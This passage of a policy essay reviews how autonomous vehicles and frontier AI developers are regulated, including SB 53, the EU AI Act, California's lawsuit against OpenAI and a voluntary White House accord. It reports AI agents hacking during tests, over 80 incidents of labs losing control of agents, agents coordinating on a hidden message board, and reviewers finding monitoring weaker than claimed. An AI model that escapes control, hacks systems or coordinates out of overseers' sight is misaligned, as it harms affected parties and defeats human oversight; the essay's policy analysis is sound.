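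States decide who may drive on their roads, and their rules differ widely. California requires permits to test autonomous cars and to use them commercially. Since July 2026, police there have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to ticket.

A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to have a safety management system covering design, production and use. It also requires the authority that approves the vehicle to audit that system, as well as assessing the safety concept and testing the car. A draft global regulation that a United Nations working party agreed in January 2026 takes a similar approach.

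Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the problem Cruise exposed. Once it is fully in force, a company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds information they need, will commit a crime, and a named senior manager can be liable too. The government plans to bring the full system into use in 2027.

There is no good evidence yet that the European approach leads to fewer crashes. Far more driverless cars operate in American and Chinese cities than in Europe, partly because American companies can start with less paperwork. European fleets are still too small for a comparison, which would have to account for how much each company drives and where.

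### California's law and the EU's

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns an AI developer's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new advanced model. It must also tell a state agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework or failing to publish or report what it must, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Protected employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

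The law gives outsiders a way to act when a company ignores its own framework, which before 2026 would only have been a broken promise. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had ignored its framework by releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that these were to include assessments of "loss of control".

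However, a company can still change its commitments if it publishes the new version and explains why. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent this. The law may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because specific commitments are easier to break.

The Hugging Face attack exposed another gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to the attack, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Regulators most need to hear about near misses like this one, and aviation regulators have long collected such reports.

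New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Such laws mainly improve the chance of detecting problems and leave most decisions about acceptable risk to the developer.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

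There appears to be no public case of the Commission fining a developer under these powers, or of California suing one under SB 53. That is not surprising so soon, and companies may already be behaving better to avoid fines or lawsuits. But without such cases, nobody can yet measure what either law has added.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

When California took an AI developer to court, it used much older laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with the rights of a whole community. Its central claim is that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, while assuring the public that its safeguards were strong (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging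 Face and other incidents*). Bonta also blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third. The state learned the larger number because it could ask questions that the company had to take seriously. Even so, California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

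OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, including a technical report and an independent report. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair point about blame, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported hacking by their models during tests, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misled the public. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

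The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court could count violations in another way and reach a far larger figure. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order it to change them. As with Cruise's permits, the order could matter more than the fine.

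The case has also moved more slowly than the technology. Bonta opened the investigation in September, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of that month. The lawsuit came about four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit, but OpenAI had released a new generation of models in the meantime. Bonta's office has been adding in-house AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

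### A "morally binding" accord and stricter bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

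The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six companies have now accepted. By 31 December 2026, each must have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

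The accord's dates make it easier to check, and a company that missed one would be embarrassed. But each company writes the standards and hires the auditor who will judge it. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit and no penalty for a bad report. It therefore does little to solve the competition problem, because a company that cuts corners loses only some goodwill. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

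Levine warned in testimony against judging such schemes by their members' records. Members of a voluntary OSHA programme have injury rates far below average, but they must have below-average rates to join and to stay in. If 100 ordinary firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some firms would still qualify after a couple of lucky years, and the programme would appear to have made them safer. Similarly, good audit results from the six signatories would be little evidence of what the accord had achieved without information on how the companies were doing before it.

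Some members of Congress want much stricter oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

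Permanent evaluators could have seen things at OpenAI that no outsider saw, such as the message board that agents were using weeks before the attack. They would also face the FAA's difficulty, because an evaluator who works beside a developer's staff every day, and depends on them to explain the systems, may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the evaluators and giving them a technical team to consult would help, but people with the skills for this work are scarce.

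California may act sooner. Its legislators introduced several bills on 7 December 2026, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a bill that would station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Another bill, SB 27, would limit how much computing power a developer may use for AI research and set a minimum for safety and security. Mowshowitz supports it in *RTFB* (2026) but writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. SB 27 would directly affect the speed of development, which mattered far more than safety spending in Gan's model of the AI race.

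The existing and proposed rules differ most in what happens to a developer that breaks them.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Strongest sanction | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | Embarrassment | Companies have agreed the first deadlines |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation | No known case by the state |
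| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Withdrawal of the model, or a fine of 3% of turnover | No known fine |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | The attorney general, through the courts | A court order and loss of profits | Lawsuit against OpenAI, undecided |
| Bills before Congress | A new federal regulator | Blocking a model | None is law |

### What independent reviewers have found

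So far, the outsiders who have learned most about AI developers have been those the developers invited in. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

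That difference matters because good safeguards might also keep the risk low for the next model, but any reassurance based on the models' limited abilities will end as the models improve, and Anthropic is working to improve them. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

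Nobody could have learned this by reading Anthropic's own report. But METR could not force the company to act on it, and a private body with a good reputation might be less frank with its next host if it feared losing access. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's way of admitting independent evaluators will amount to meaningful oversight.

Outside reviewers found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since addressed them. This is the clearest case of outside review changing practice at an AI developer, although no one can yet tell how many incidents it will prevent. OpenAI had invited the reviewers after a public disaster and had strong reasons to be seen to act on their findings.

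The NTSB cannot order a company to change its practices either. But it has a legal right to the evidence after an accident, publishes its conclusions whether or not the company likes them, and can return without an invitation.
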